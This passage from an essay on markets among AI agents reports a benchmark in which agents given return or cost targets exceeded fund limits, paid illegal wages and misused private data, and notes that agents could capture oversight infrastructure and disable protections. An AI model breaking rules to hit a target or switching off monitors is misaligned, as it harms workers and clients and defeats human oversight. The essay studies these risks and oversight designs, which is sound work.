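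Overpricing a bounded service makes it expensive and can also lead clients to use too little of it. A client who sees translation offered at $6 when it costs $2 may use less than would be best, just as if translators were scarce. Bichler and colleagues also point out that average prices show how much buyers lose but not how the loss happens. To find that out, an inspector needs the price of every transaction, in sequence, and a record of what each agent could see when it set its price.

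### Breaking rules to meet a target

Economic pressure can also lead agents to break rules without being asked to. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduces EconSafeBench, a set of 828 test cases in which agents trade, give financial advice, set wages and run online shops. Each case has a rule the agent should follow, such as paying the legal minimum wage or disclosing a fee. The eight models tested broke the rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions.

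In some cases the user asked the agent to break a rule, in others another party pushed for it, and in others the agent had only a performance goal. With only a goal, the models still broke the rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of their actions. In one group of cases, a fund could put only a limited share of its money into a single asset. All eight models refused when a user asked them outright to exceed the limit, but two of them exceeded it in more than 90% of their actions when they had only a target for returns.

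Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 rounds, making the target harder to meet every ten rounds. In the fund test, no model broke the limit in the first ten rounds. Once the target was too high to reach legally, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. In the wage test, the target eventually fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models then paid illegal wages at least some of the time, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. When the target stayed at its original level, neither test had any violations.

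These final targets could not be met without breaking the law, so the tests are harsher than most real jobs. But competition can produce such targets without anyone setting them. If some services skip a privacy check, they can bid less than it costs to do the job properly, and a service that must win work to survive then has to skip the check too. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same risk and suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. This would work only if the certificates are reliable and buyers value them.

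Software can enforce numerical rules directly by rejecting a trade above the limit or a wage below the minimum, whatever the agent's target. This is another case where a fixed limit works better than a price. Other rules, such as those on privacy, are harder to enforce automatically. In the privacy cases, the models misused private information in 17.7% to 41.7% of their actions, and GLM-5, the safest model overall, had the worst result.

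### Building the market on purpose

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify markets among AI agents in two ways. A market may be designed for a purpose (*intentional*) or arise as people start using agents (*spontaneous*). It may also be sealed off from the human economy (*impermeable*) or allow money, goods and problems to pass between the two (*permeable*). They think present trends lead to a large market that is both spontaneous and permeable.

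The main danger of a permeable market is that a failure among AI agents could spread to human businesses before anyone could react. Automated trading is thought to have set off a similarly sudden collapse in share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010. But a completely sealed market would be useless, because its services could not do anything for people outside it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

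Tomašev and colleagues also propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The aim is that no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover credits to their own. If one traveller cares about the beach and another about public transport, their agents can bid for different hotels and both do well. But with a single resource like compute, equal budgets buy equal shares, which was not the best plan for the three services. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that a more skilled agent may still bid more effectively with the same budget.

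They suggest three levels of oversight. Automated monitors would watch every transaction, other automated systems would investigate suspicious ones and could freeze accounts, and people would decide the most difficult cases. All three levels would rely on records that nobody can alter. They also recommend laws that hold a group of agents responsible as a unit, open technical standards, small supervised trials, and support for workers whom agents displace.

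*Distributional AGI Safety* adds "circuit breakers" that slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous, small taxes on transactions, and limits on the power any group of agents can gather. It also acknowledges that the whole approach is vulnerable because enforcing such rules takes some central infrastructure, and whoever captured it, whether people or the agents themselves, could switch the protections off. The monitors would have much the same view of the whole system as an integrator, though they would not decide every tradeoff.

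### Prices that reset and markets that stay open

How serious the objections are depends on the design. In one design, a single company owns all the services, a price-setter finds new shadow prices for each task, and no service keeps any money afterwards. In the other, agents with different owners trade in an open market and keep their earnings from one task to the next.

| Objection | Prices reset for every task | Open market |
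|---|---|---|
| Wealth gives a stake beyond the task | No wealth to carry over | Applies fully |
| The system pursues a goal that nobody chose | Limited, because the company sets the values and can stop between tasks | Applies, and no one party can stop it |
| Measured reward differs from what users want | Applies | Applies, and careless services can outbid careful ones |
| Sellers keep prices high | No sellers, though services may misstate their demand | Applies, depending on what agents can see |
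| Pressure leads to broken rules | Applies if the company sets targets too high | Applies, and competition can add to the pressure |

Resetting prices is therefore safer on most of these points, but only if the reset is thorough. The pricing agents with summaries carried written plans from one update to the next, and a service that did the same could pursue a strategy over many tasks without owning anything. A company that wants strict limits should clear the service's notes as well as its balance. Developers could also undo the reset by keeping whichever version of a service obtained the most compute. They should instead judge a service by the quality of its work within a fixed allowance.

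A thorough reset also has a drawback, because a service that keeps neither money nor notes cannot profit later from work like the glossary for ten manuals. In an open market, an owner could make that investment and build a reputation that gives it a reason to treat clients well.

A company can also combine the two designs. If the forecasting service can buy data from outside sellers, those sellers may keep their prices high or offer data that only looks useful, even though the company resets its own prices every night. The company can limit the damage by giving the service a fixed sum for each purchase and taking back any money it doesn't spend.
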